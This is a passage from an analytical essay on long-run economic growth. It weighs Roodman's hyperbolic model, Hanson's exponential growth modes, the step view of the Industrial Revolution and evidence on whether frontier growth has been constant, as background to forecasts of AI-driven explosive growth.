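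Roodman tested the effect of consistent bias in the data by shifting every figure by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Lowering the oldest figures by 63%, and later ones by progressively less, reduced *B* to 0.49 and moved the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying the oldest figures by 2.7, again with smaller changes to later ones, increased *B* to 0.62 and moved the date to 2043. The forecast is therefore not sensitive to a consistent bias in the ancient data. The test does not cover errors that change the shape of the early record, such as a population boom placed in the wrong millennium.

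Changing the data source had a larger effect. The economist Brad De Long built a separate GWP series that ends in 2000. To compare the two, Roodman cut off his own series in the same year and fitted the model to both. The median explosion year was 2022 with De Long's data and 2031 with Roodman's.

The 2031 figure may be more important. With data through 2000, the model put the explosion 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 delayed the predicted date by 16 years, to 2047, which was still 28 years away. The predicted date receded almost as fast as time passed, so the model is missing something about recent growth.

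### Too slow for the nineteenth century, too fast for the twenty-first

Roodman looked for such problems by fitting the model only to the data before each observation and checking where the next value fell among the simulated outcomes. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the outcomes simulated from data through 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier growth. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. These runs suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past rather than a chance outcome of the same process.

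Roodman's fitted values of *s* and *B* show how the errors developed. In the table, the equation starts from actual output at the beginning of each period and omits the shocks.

| Period | Growth from the fitted equation | Actual GWP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
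| 1970–1980 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

Growth has not accelerated in the four decades since the equation caught up with it around 1980, and by 2010–2019 it was half what the equation gives. Someone who trusts the long record could read this table as showing that the world ran ahead of its trend for 150 years and then slowed while the trend caught up, but that would explain the slowdown only until about 1980.

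The forecast explosion date depends on the current growth rate. At 2019 output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, so it puts the explosion less than 30 years away. Starting from the actual rate of about 3%, with the same value of *B*, would put it 60 years away.

The recent misses don't count more heavily against the model partly because its shocks are so large. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to *B* to keep the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random economic history has been. With his fitted values, the shocks at 2019 output have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, so nine years of growth at half the expected rate would be a miss of only about one standard deviation. Actual world growth stayed between about −1% and 6% in every year from 2001 to 2019. With shocks of a realistic size, the last few decades would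 be much stronger evidence that *B* is now well below 0.55.

### Steady growth as a coincidence

Roodman argues that standard theory doesn't explain the recent steady growth that some take as the natural state of a modern economy. The growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s produces steady growth in output only because, like most of the long-range projections, it assumes steady growth in technology. When Roodman made every input, including technology and population, depend on output, steady growth essentially disappeared, and his simulated economies either decayed or exploded, depending on where they started.

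In one pair of simulations, two economies had the same population and differed by only 0.3% in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills. The better-endowed one hardly changed for a long time and then grew explosively from around 1800, a date Roodman chose the starting values to produce. The other never escaped poverty. Growth exploded even though each advance in technology made the next one harder, because the economy had more and more to invest in research.

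Economists call the underlying difficulty a knife-edge problem. Suppose that the number of researchers is fixed, and that the level of technology, *A*, affects how easily they make further advances:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *A*^(φ − 1)

Here *c* is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers. If φ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and technology grows at the constant rate *c*. If φ is even slightly higher, growth speeds up as technology improves and eventually explodes, and if it is slightly lower, growth slows toward zero. Many growth models set φ to 1, and Kremer reports Charles Jones's objection that this choice is arbitrary. Nothing known about research requires that value, so constant growth looks like a coincidence.

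The knife-edge argument is weaker over 150 years than over an unlimited period. American income per person has doubled only about four times since 1870. If technology rose by the same multiple, a φ of 0.9 would have slowed growth from 2% to about 1.5%, and a φ of 1.1 would have raised it to about 2.6%. Growth can therefore look fairly steady for 150 years if φ is close to 1. Semi-endogenous growth theory also avoids the knife-edge, because it lets φ be less than 1 and relies on a growing number of researchers to keep technology advancing. The knife-edge argument is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as a law of nature, but on its own it gives no reason to expect growth to speed up rather than slow down.

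### A sign of instability, not a date

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite in 2047. He compares the infinity to the point where a physical theory stops working because a factor that was safe to leave out has become important. He suggests three factors that his model leaves out.

First, the equation ignores delay by assuming that people discover, spread and invest in ideas instantly and continuously. Real inventions take time to adopt, so output would reach some very large number instead of infinity. The predicted explosion is then less absurd, though still almost as dramatic.

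The model also holds fixed the share of output that people invest in each input. That assumption may cause little error when growth is slow, but people would surely change how much they save, work and spend on research if the economy were doubling every year or two.

The third omission is the natural world. Roodman ran another simulation in which natural resources slowly renew and economic activity uses them up. The explosion came about a thousand years earlier than before, because resources were growing too. The boom then exhausted them, and output fell to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, but the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting endless growth.

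He himself concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might take off, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. This conclusion is easier to defend than the 2047 date but much less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, since an unstable economy could collapse before anyone builds it.

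## The case for expecting steps between growth regimes

Roodman's equation underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1980. Such errors would arise if growth had moved from one fairly steady rate to a higher one and then stayed there. If that is what happened, forecasters have reason to distrust both records. The frontier series covers only one regime, so it can't show how regimes end, and a smooth curve fitted to the world series turns a few large changes into a continuous acceleration.

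Economic historians often describe the past in similar terms. Mokyr (2018) holds that economies were in a stationary state for about 97% of recorded history, with slow, intermittent and reversible growth, and that sustained growth began with the Industrial Revolution.

### Growth as a sum of exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this kind of description into a formal model. He treated world output since 2 million BCE as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant doubling time. In his revision of May 2000, the best fit has four terms:

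output = *a* × 2^(*t*/230,000) + *b* × 2^(*t*/860) + *c* × 2^(*t*/58) + *d* × 2^(*t*/15)

Here *t* is time in years, and *a* to *d* set the size of each term at the starting date. Every term is present from the beginning, but the fast-growing ones start far too small to notice. A growth mode is a period when one term makes up almost all of output and the growth rate is nearly constant. The rate rises when a faster-growing term overtakes that one.

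| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest term from | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Such a change can arrive suddenly. Suppose the economy doubles every 20 years, except for a sector that makes up 1% of output and doubles every two. At first, that sector adds only 0.3 percentage points to total growth. Fifteen years later it is half the economy, which is then growing by about 20% a year. The next mode could therefore already exist without visibly affecting GWP. Hanson adds that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so a forecaster who treated each one as the start of a new mode would nearly always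 be wrong.

He suggests that faster growth modes did not come earlier because each may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A few million foragers, for instance, could not have supported cities or factories.

The 58-year mode has no obvious meaning. It seems to be there because a plain sum of modes makes every transition sharp, and the Industrial Revolution was gradual. Hanson therefore prefers a version with three modes, in which two modes *x* and *y* combine as (*x*^*p* + *y*^*p*)^(1/*p*). The total's growth rate is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weights shift more slowly when *p* is smaller. Hanson estimates *p* at 2.4 for hunting and farming, which competed for the same land and labor, and at 0.094 for farming and industry, which helped each other.

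The preferred version of the step model has a slow second transition, and as a result its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by about 12% a year. The world economy has never come near that rate. The model fits the data only because it puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, with growth still rising. Like Roodman's curve, it overestimates recent growth, since its fitted values imply GWP growth above 5% a year in the 2010s, when the actual figure was 3.5%.

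The four-term sum fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola. This comparison overstates the sum's advantage because the sum has eight adjustable parameters for 54 data points, only two of which are from before 10,000 BCE.

### Projecting the next mode

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than the previous mode and in how much the economy grows before it arrives.

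In the three-mode version, the economy doubled 144 to 246 times as fast in each new mode as in the one before. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than it had since 2 million BCE.

The date is much less certain, because it depends on which version of the model he uses and which quantity he assumes is similar from mode to mode.

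| Version | Quantity assumed similar | Implied dates of the next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Four terms | Doublings of total output | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| Three modes | Doublings of total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| Three modes | Doublings of the leading term alone | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he revised the paper. For the last date in each row, he went outside economic history and used the growth of the largest animal brains as another past mode. These brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million. He acknowledges that brain size is not directly comparable with world output. Without the brain data, the preferred version has two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and one of those is supposedly only half finished.

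The projected speed is less precise than the three similar speed-up factors make it look, because one of them depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. World output doubled about every 15 years at its postwar peak. Using that figure for industry makes it about 60 times as fast as farming, and another speed-up of 60 gives a doubling time of three months, not two weeks. The forecast has also changed. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) predicted a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. Hanson's summary two years later put the transition within a century and the doubling time at two weeks.

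He tested the model on old data. Fitted to figures up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35 over the twentieth century, and the actual factor was 37. The three-mode version predicted 22, mostly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. The four-term result is impressive, but it concerns a transition that was well under way by 1900. To test the forecasting method, one would have to predict industry from the record of hunting and farming alone, and that record contains only one earlier speed-up, the change from hunting to farming.

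Davidson seems right to conclude that there may be no pattern in the timing of such changes, and that nobody could detect one from so few examples. The model shows that a sudden rise in growth would be consistent with history, but it can't support a date.

### One slow step

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, defends a simpler history, in which growth was low for millennia with no clear upward trend, rose once over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and has not made a comparable jump since. Davidson dates this slow step to between 1500 and 1900, and suggests that a defender of this view should probably add another step around 10,000 BCE, when farming began.

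The smooth-acceleration model and the slow step agree about the last few centuries, so the evidence that could separate them comes from before 1500, when the data are least reliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he tested whether population growth had risen with population up to 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth, so the data neither establish acceleration nor rule out a good deal of it. Davidson fitted Roodman's model to GWP before 1600 and got an exponent of 0.18. Starting the series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE raised it to 0.50.

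The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1600 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year before that date and 0.073% a year from then to 1600. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher than the estimate, the two rates become about 0.04% and 0.05%, and most of the acceleration disappears. If the estimate is too high by the same factor, they become 0.03% and 0.10%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argued for smooth acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

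Christiano's main objection was that a history of separate exponentials has more adjustable parts than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is false and needs stronger evidence. He also pointed out that growth kept rising after 1500, in the period with the best data, which doesn't fit an abrupt change well. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look abrupt, and that potatoes and corn from the Americas gave population an unusual boost at the start of it. This is a fair answer, but a step that takes four centuries looks almost the same as smooth acceleration in the only period where the two could be distinguished.

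Garfinkel bases his positive case on how differently these economies worked. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and goods and news traveled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. Organized research contributed almost nothing to growth. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, because something has to make them all change together. In response, Garfinkel cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that several of these changes caused one another. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made labor-saving machines profitable, and the resulting industries supported more invention. This explains why England could cross a threshold that other countries had not, including China, which had many times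 more people. That is hard to explain if invention depends only on population.

Garfinkel considered the two histories about equally plausible, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The choice between them matters less for forecasting than the long debate suggests. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in modes, growth in the current mode should be slower than on a super-exponential curve, but a much faster mode might replace it. The step view therefore removes the reason to expect a gradual climb toward 30% growth, but growth could still reach that rate.

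### Running growth backward

Even without ancient data, we can tell that early growth must have been slower than modern growth. People need a minimum income to survive, and projecting modern growth backward soon takes income below that minimum. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who has worked on AI and growth, made this argument in his review of Davidson's report, following the economist Lant Pritchett.

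American income per person was about $3,000 in 1870, in 2009 dollars. If it had also grown by 2% a year before then, it would have been about $2 a year in 1500 and would have reached the subsistence level, roughly $600 in the same dollars, only in about 1790. So 2% growth cannot have lasted more than about 80 years before 1870, and growth over most of history must have been close to zero.

This proves that growth rose, but not whether it rose gradually or all at once. Benjamin Jones notes that it is consistent with both a slow acceleration over thousands of years and a single step in the nineteenth century. Someone who prefers the step can describe frontier income as moving from stagnation to a constant growth rate, perhaps through a gradual take-off. But the same history can be divided into more than two regimes to support acceleration, with progress speeding up after the Stone Age, again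 after the printing press and again with industry. Choosing between these accounts would take a record of growth in whichever country was leading at each point.

Davidson's report argues that another tenfold increase in growth has a precedent, because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. Benjamin Jones also objects that this ratio depends on the starting rate. If early growth was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, yet nobody would take that as a precedent for infinite growth. The increase in percentage points depends much less on the starting rate. Growth has risen by about three points, and never by anything close to the nearly thirty that another tenfold increase would require.

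Davidson replied with two imaginary economists in the year 1600. One argues that growth has increased tenfold before and might do so again. The other objects that 3% growth is beyond all precedent, because history shows an increase of only 0.3 points. The second economist would have been wrong to dismiss 3% growth. Davidson would also count only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP, to keep the ratio between rates from becoming arbitrarily large. His reply shows that a lack of precedent doesn't make 30% growth impossible, but not that such growth is likely, since the example relies on knowing what happened after 1600.

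The review is stronger on how extreme 30% growth would be. Over 25 years it would multiply income by about 700, which Benjamin Jones rounds up to 1,000. American income today is only about 100 times the survival minimum, so people would have to repeat all the material progress in history several times within a generation. They would also have to replace most equipment and infrastructure, despite resistance from everyone who owned the old equipment or had trained to use it. Davidson replies that if advanced AI let everyone consume what people spending $1 million a year consume now, average income would rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure. This is optimistic, because much of what such people buy, like land in desirable places, is scarce.

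### The ignorance story

The step view fits well with the argument that growth could rise again because nobody knows for certain why it rose before. Davidson calls this the "ignorance story" and extends it to the frontier record, since the reasons for steady frontier growth are uncertain too. A forecaster who accepts the ignorance story gives some weight to extrapolating each record and some to outcomes that neither extrapolation would predict.

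Someone who accepts that growth came in steps can rule out explosive growth only if they have a reason to think there will be no more steps. Being unable to imagine the next step is not enough. People in 1600 could not have described a steam-powered cotton mill, but they would have been wrong to conclude that growth would never rise.

This argument is hard to refute, mostly because its conclusion is so limited. It is a reason not to rule out a step up in growth, but it doesn't justify confidently predicting one. It applies equally to a fall in growth, which could also have unforeseen causes. Davidson puts more weight on a specific theory, in which growth accelerated for as long as rising output led to a larger population. He therefore gives explosive growth only about a 2% chance by 2100 if nobody develops AI that can do the work of people, though he thinks 5 to 10% would also be reasonable.

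### A probability from counting alone

Ignorance can be turned into a number, at some risk of making it look like knowledge. The following calculation is an original illustration and comes from none of the works named above. It uses the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance of an event from nothing but a count of past cases. The rule begins by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is:

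*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Frontier growth has gone about 150 years without another step, and 74 years remain until 2100. The chance of a step by then is 74 ÷ 225, or about one in three.

This figure depends heavily on how one counts. A longer record includes two steps, farming and industry, and the rule extends easily to records with more than one step. One can also count doublings of world output instead of years. At 3% growth a year, output would double about three more times by 2100.

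| Unit | Record begins | Steps in the record | Chance of a step by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1870 | 0 in 150 | 33% |
| Years | 10,000 BCE | 2 in 12,000 | 2% |
| Doublings of output | 1870 | 0 in 6 | 30% |
| Doublings of output | 10,000 BCE | 2 in 15.5 | 41% |

The 2% comes from treating a year of the Stone Age as being as informative as a year of the twentieth century. Anyone who thinks change depends on how much people produce and invent will prefer to count doublings rather than years. But that choice assumes a theory of growth, and the rule was supposed to work without one.

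The one-in-three figure is also based on a count that begins just after a step and leaves that step out, because economists start the frontier series in about 1870, when growth had already changed. The 150 years without a step would be better evidence if the start date had been chosen for an unrelated reason. With no steps in the record, the figure depends heavily on the assumption that every possible yearly probability of a step is equally likely at the outset. That assumption implies that a new growth regime is as likely as not in any given year, which few people would believe before seeing the record.

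The rule also doesn't specify a step's size or direction. A lasting fall in frontier growth from 2% to 1% would count as a step, and so would a rise to 4%, which is still far below the 20 to 30% that defines transformative AI.

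## Whether frontier growth has really been constant

The count of 150 years without a step and every projection that sets frontier growth at 2% a year depend on that growth having been steady since about 1870. American income per person supports this assumption surprisingly well, at least until 2000. Most other records of rich countries don't support it, and even in the United States the steady average may have come from causes that are running out.

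### The American record since 1870

In Angus Maddison's figures, American income per person has grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 1870. The round figure of 2% comes from a series in which Jones joined Maddison's estimates for the years before 1929 to the US government's national accounts. Growth has swung widely around both averages. In Maddison's figures, income fell by about 30% between 1929 and 1933, then rose so fast during the Second World War that by 1944 it was nearly 80% above its 1929 level. It fell by about a quarter in the next two years.

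Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American income since 1880 and uses it to forecast income in 1987. The forecast is about 5% too high, so it overestimates annual growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point over 58 years that included a depression and a world war. But the same line extended to 2018 would be about 15% too high, based on the Maddison Project's later data.

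Jones also found no trend in the growth rate. Average growth in 1880–1929 and in 1950–1987 differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but growth varies so much from year to year that the estimated difference is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9 points, so this test alone does not rule out a doubling of the underlying growth rate.

That interval probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because American income has tended to return to its trend after a shock. Ben-David and Papell (1994) tested 16 countries for this tendency in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Before allowing for breaks in trend, they could reject the hypothesis that shocks to income are permanent only for the United States. If slumps and booms largely cancel out, a long-run average is more reliable than the yearly swings suggest.

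Ben-David and Papell then estimated from the data the year in which each country's trend most likely broke. For American income per person it was 1929, with underlying growth of 1.67% a year before and 2.09% after. Part of the increase was recovery from the Depression. Income returned to its old path in 1940, and from then to 1989 growth averaged 1.9%, only 0.2 points faster than before the crash.

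Growth since 2000 is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. The growth rates below come from Maddison Project income estimates that *Real GDP per capita* (Kitov and Kitov, 2021) lists for selected years.

| Period | United States | Britain | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1980–1990 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
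| 2000–2010 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2010–2018 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

*Growth in income per person, percent per year.*

American income grew by 2.3% a year from 1960 to 2000 and by 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2018. If it had grown by 2% a year after 2000, it would have been 18% higher in 2018 than it was. The financial crisis of 2008 explains part of the shortfall, but economists usually date the slowdown in American productivity to the mid-2000s. The shortfall after 1929 was much deeper but closed in about a decade, while this one remained after 18 years. That suggests long-run growth is slipping below 2%, although 18 years of data starting at the top of a boom aren't enough to prove it.

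### Hindsight in choosing the frontier

Davidson notes that the steady trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. In Jones's tests, average growth was higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929 by 1.6 percentage points in Britain, 2.2 in Germany and 4.0 in Japan. It then declined in much of Europe, and in France it fell by almost a percentage point per decade between 1950 and 1988. Ben-David and Papell found faster growth after the break in 15 of their 16 countries. Even without the recovery years, growth rose from 1.1% to 1.7% a year in Britain and from 1.2% to 3.1% in France.

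Most of this is weak evidence that the frontier itself accelerated. France, Germany and Japan were rebuilding after the war and catching up with the United States, and their growth slowed as they got closer. British growth is also uncertain because the estimates themselves differ. Kitov and Kitov report that income per person since 1955 has grown about threefold on the Maddison Project's figures, or roughly 1.8% a year, and three and a half times on those of Britain's statistical office, or roughly 2.0% a year.

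The comparison does show that American steadiness is unusual, and economists chose the United States as the frontier knowing how its history turned out. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) uses Britain for the years before 1914 and the United States after that. A forecaster in 1870 would have picked Britain as the frontier, or perhaps Australia, which was slightly richer on Maddison's figures. British income per person then grew by 1.0% a year up to 1913. Ben-David and Papell estimate that Australia's underlying growth was only about 0.5% a year until the late 1920s.

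Measuring frontier growth by the country that eventually took the lead overstates it, because a country can overtake the leader only by growing faster. If we instead follow whichever of Britain and the United States was ahead at the time, frontier income grew by about 1.2% a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.6% from 1913 to 1950, 2.4% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.6% since. The rate averaged 1.6% but was not constant. It doubled between the first period and the third, which is far less than a tenfold rise, and then fell back.

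### The frontier before 1870

The changes are much larger further back. The table gives growth in income per person on Maddison's estimates.

| Period | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1820–1870 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

The American figure for 1700–1820 is the least meaningful. Maddison counted the indigenous population as well as the colonists, so average income rose partly because colonists became a larger share of the population. The figures for Britain and France don't have this problem, and their growth rates rose about fivefold after 1820.

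Philippon follows British income back to 1600 and finds almost no growth until around 1650. His estimates imply growth of about 0.4% a year from then until 1830, and about 1% from 1830 to 1914. Some of the early growth may have come from longer hours, since rural households took on more spinning and weaving after 1650.

Paul Romer published the best-known version of this comparison in 1986, in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*. He took the country with the highest output per hour worked in each period and listed how fast its output per hour grew.

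| Leading country | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% |
| Britain | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| Britain | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

The last increase is partly due to Romer's choice of measure and end date. He used output per hour, which grew faster than income per person during the twentieth century because working hours fell. His table stops in 1979, early in a long slowdown. The earlier increases don't depend on either choice.

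Romer found the same pattern within countries. According to Ben-David and Papell, he found that American growth, averaged over 40-year periods, rose between 1840 and 1978, and that growth trended upward in eight of eleven countries. They add that the economic historian Moses Abramovitz, who used moving averages, found that American growth slowed between 1870 and 1953. Both can be right, since Abramovitz's period leaves out nearly all of both the increase before 1870 and the postwar boom, which Romer's includes.

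Frontier growth accelerated too, and much of its apparent constancy comes from starting the record in 1870. Starting 50 years earlier lowers average American growth to the 1.7% that Roodman reports. Starting several centuries earlier also changes the shape of the curve, and Roodman's model ends in an explosion even when he fits it to French income alone.

A reasonable defense of the later start is that industrialization is probably a different process from the sustained growth that follows it, which is why Jones restricted his tests to advanced economies. If so, including the eighteenth century would mix two kinds of growth. But this defense assumes that industrialization was a one-time change, which is part of the dispute.

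### New goods and price indexes

Growth might also have accelerated since 1870 without the statistics showing it. Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index overstates inflation, they understate real growth. Price indexes handle new goods badly. A smartphone can replace a camera, a map and a music player, but the index misses much of that gain. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and that new products and better quality accounted for more than half of the error.

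An error of that size matters a great deal for living standards, but it can hide an acceleration only if it has increased over time. If growth had always been one percentage point faster than the statistics show, the frontier would have grown steadily at about 3% a year instead of 2%.

Earlier centuries have the same problem. No estimate of income in 1800 or 1900 captures the full value of vaccination, railways or cheap cotton clothing. William Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2018 survey of economists, found in the 1990s that ordinary price indexes had missed most of the fall in the cost of artificial light since 1800. It is hard to say whether statisticians miss more today than they would have then. Better price indexes would probably raise measured growth in every period, but it is unclear whether they would change the trend.

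### Where steady growth came from

Growth can be steady even when the process behind it can't last. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, distinguishes a balanced growth path, on which an economy could stay forever, from what he calls a constant growth path, on which growth is steady only because something else keeps rising. His example is an economy that invests a larger share of its output every year. Its income per person could grow at a constant rate for decades, but the share can't exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, growth slows to a lower long-run rate.

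Jones argues that the United States has been on such a path. Americans aged 25 and over averaged about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Research effort rose even faster, with the share of workers in research and development more than quadrupling across the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain combined. Jones counts all five countries because ideas discovered in one are available to the others.

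He then divided the growth in American output per hour from 1950 to 1993 among its sources. Wage studies suggest that each year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7%, so four extra years add about 28%, or 0.63 percentage points a year over the period.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 | 49% |
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
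| Growing labor force in the five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 3% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

Rising schooling and research effort account for about 80% of growth. In Jones's model, only population growth can sustain growth indefinitely, and on its own it would have raised output per hour by about 0.3% a year. Jones also checked whether mismeasured growth would change that 80% share, and found that schooling and research would still account for 78% of growth if output per hour had really risen by 3% a year.

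His later work reaches similar conclusions. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he adds a third temporary source of growth, the better use of talent. Barriers that had kept many women and Black men out of skilled work fell after 1960, and the gain can't be repeated once the barriers are gone. He still attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), he calls the gains from education and research investment inherently temporary.

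The figure for research is the weakest part of the accounting. For the table above, Jones set the effect of research effort on productivity at the value that makes the parts add up to total growth, rather than measuring it separately. The calculation shows that rising research effort could explain half of American growth, provided that research drives productivity. In an alternative version he estimated the effect statistically, and the share of growth due to population ranged from 3% to 20%, but the lasting component is small in both versions.

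Growth that comes from a rising share of researchers is temporary, but it could last for many decades. Fewer than 1% of workers in these countries were researchers in 1993. If the share started at 0.75% and kept growing by 3.6% a year, as it had since 1950, it would reach 10% in about 2065 and 100% only after 2125. The limit on the share therefore doesn't guarantee a slowdown this century, though governments and companies might stop increasing research spending long before they reach it.

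Education is closer to its limit. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, report that the increase in schooling slowed markedly for Americans born after 1950 and had stopped for the most recent generations. Average schooling in the workforce keeps rising for a while as older, less educated workers retire, so the effect on growth arrives late and gradually. The weak growth since 2000 is roughly what this account predicts, but several other explanations predict it too.

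### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon questions whether growth was exponential even before the recent slowdown. His subject is total factor productivity, the measure of technology in the standard projections. In the usual model, productivity grows by a constant percentage. In Philippon's additive model, it grows by a constant amount:

productivity next year = productivity this year + *b*

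If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, *b* is 0.0245, so growth in the first year is 2.45%. By about 1988, productivity has doubled, so the same yearly increase is only 1.2% of it, and by 2019 it is 0.9%.

Both models fit past data well, so Philippon compares their forecasts. He imagines two forecasters in 1983 who know American productivity since 1947. One assumes it will keep growing by a constant percentage (the exponential model), and the other by a constant amount (the additive model). The additive forecast comes much closer to actual productivity through 2019. When he repeats the exercise for 1890 to 2019, updating the forecasts every year, the exponential model's errors are 25% to 40% larger. The additive model also does better in all 23 countries he examines.

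Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more formal test. They began by giving the exponential model a 90% probability, then updated it based on how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. They also let the growth rate drift over time, which gives the exponential model a better chance. The data were inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022 nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model.

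The additive model also needs adjustment, though, because productivity can't have grown by the same amount every year throughout history. Extending the pre-1930 trend backward would make it zero in 1831. Philippon therefore adds breaks in about 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly amount jumps. It more than tripled at the 1930 break, which he attributes to the spread of electricity. The result also depends on his measure of productivity. If he removes the effect of better education, the yearly amounts shrink slightly over time. Even if productivity grows additively, output per hour doesn't, because businesses invest in more capital as productivity rises. These results are better evidence that percentage growth has been falling since the mid-twentieth century than that productivity follows a law of constant yearly increases.

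The difference is large over a century. The additive forecast in the table assumes that capital receives a third of income, and every row assumes constant hours worked per person.

| Assumption from 2026 on | Growth per year | Income per person in 2100, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard frontier trend | 2.0% | 4.3 |
| US average since 1820 | 1.7% | 3.5 |
| US average, 2000–2018 | 1.0% | 2.1 |
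| Additive productivity | 1.2%, falling to 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Only the lasting part of growth in Jones (2002) | 0.3% | 1.3 |

Every alternative in the table is lower than the standard forecast. Someone who doubts that frontier growth has been constant could therefore reasonably expect less growth than the frontier camp does, and think an explosion even less likely.

Philippon's breaks are the main reason in this evidence to expect faster growth. From their frequency, he estimates that the chance of a new one is about 0.5% to 1% a year, which implies a 31% to 52% chance by 2100. The estimate rests on only three breaks, and he chose their dates after seeing the whole record. Even after the break of the 1930s, by far the largest, productivity rose each year by only about 3.3% of its 1933 level. A break of that size would make output per hour grow by about 5% a year once businesses had invested in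 the extra capital, and that rate would then decline. Explosive growth would require a break several times larger than any Philippon finds since 1600.

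## Why growth stopped accelerating and whether AI could restart it

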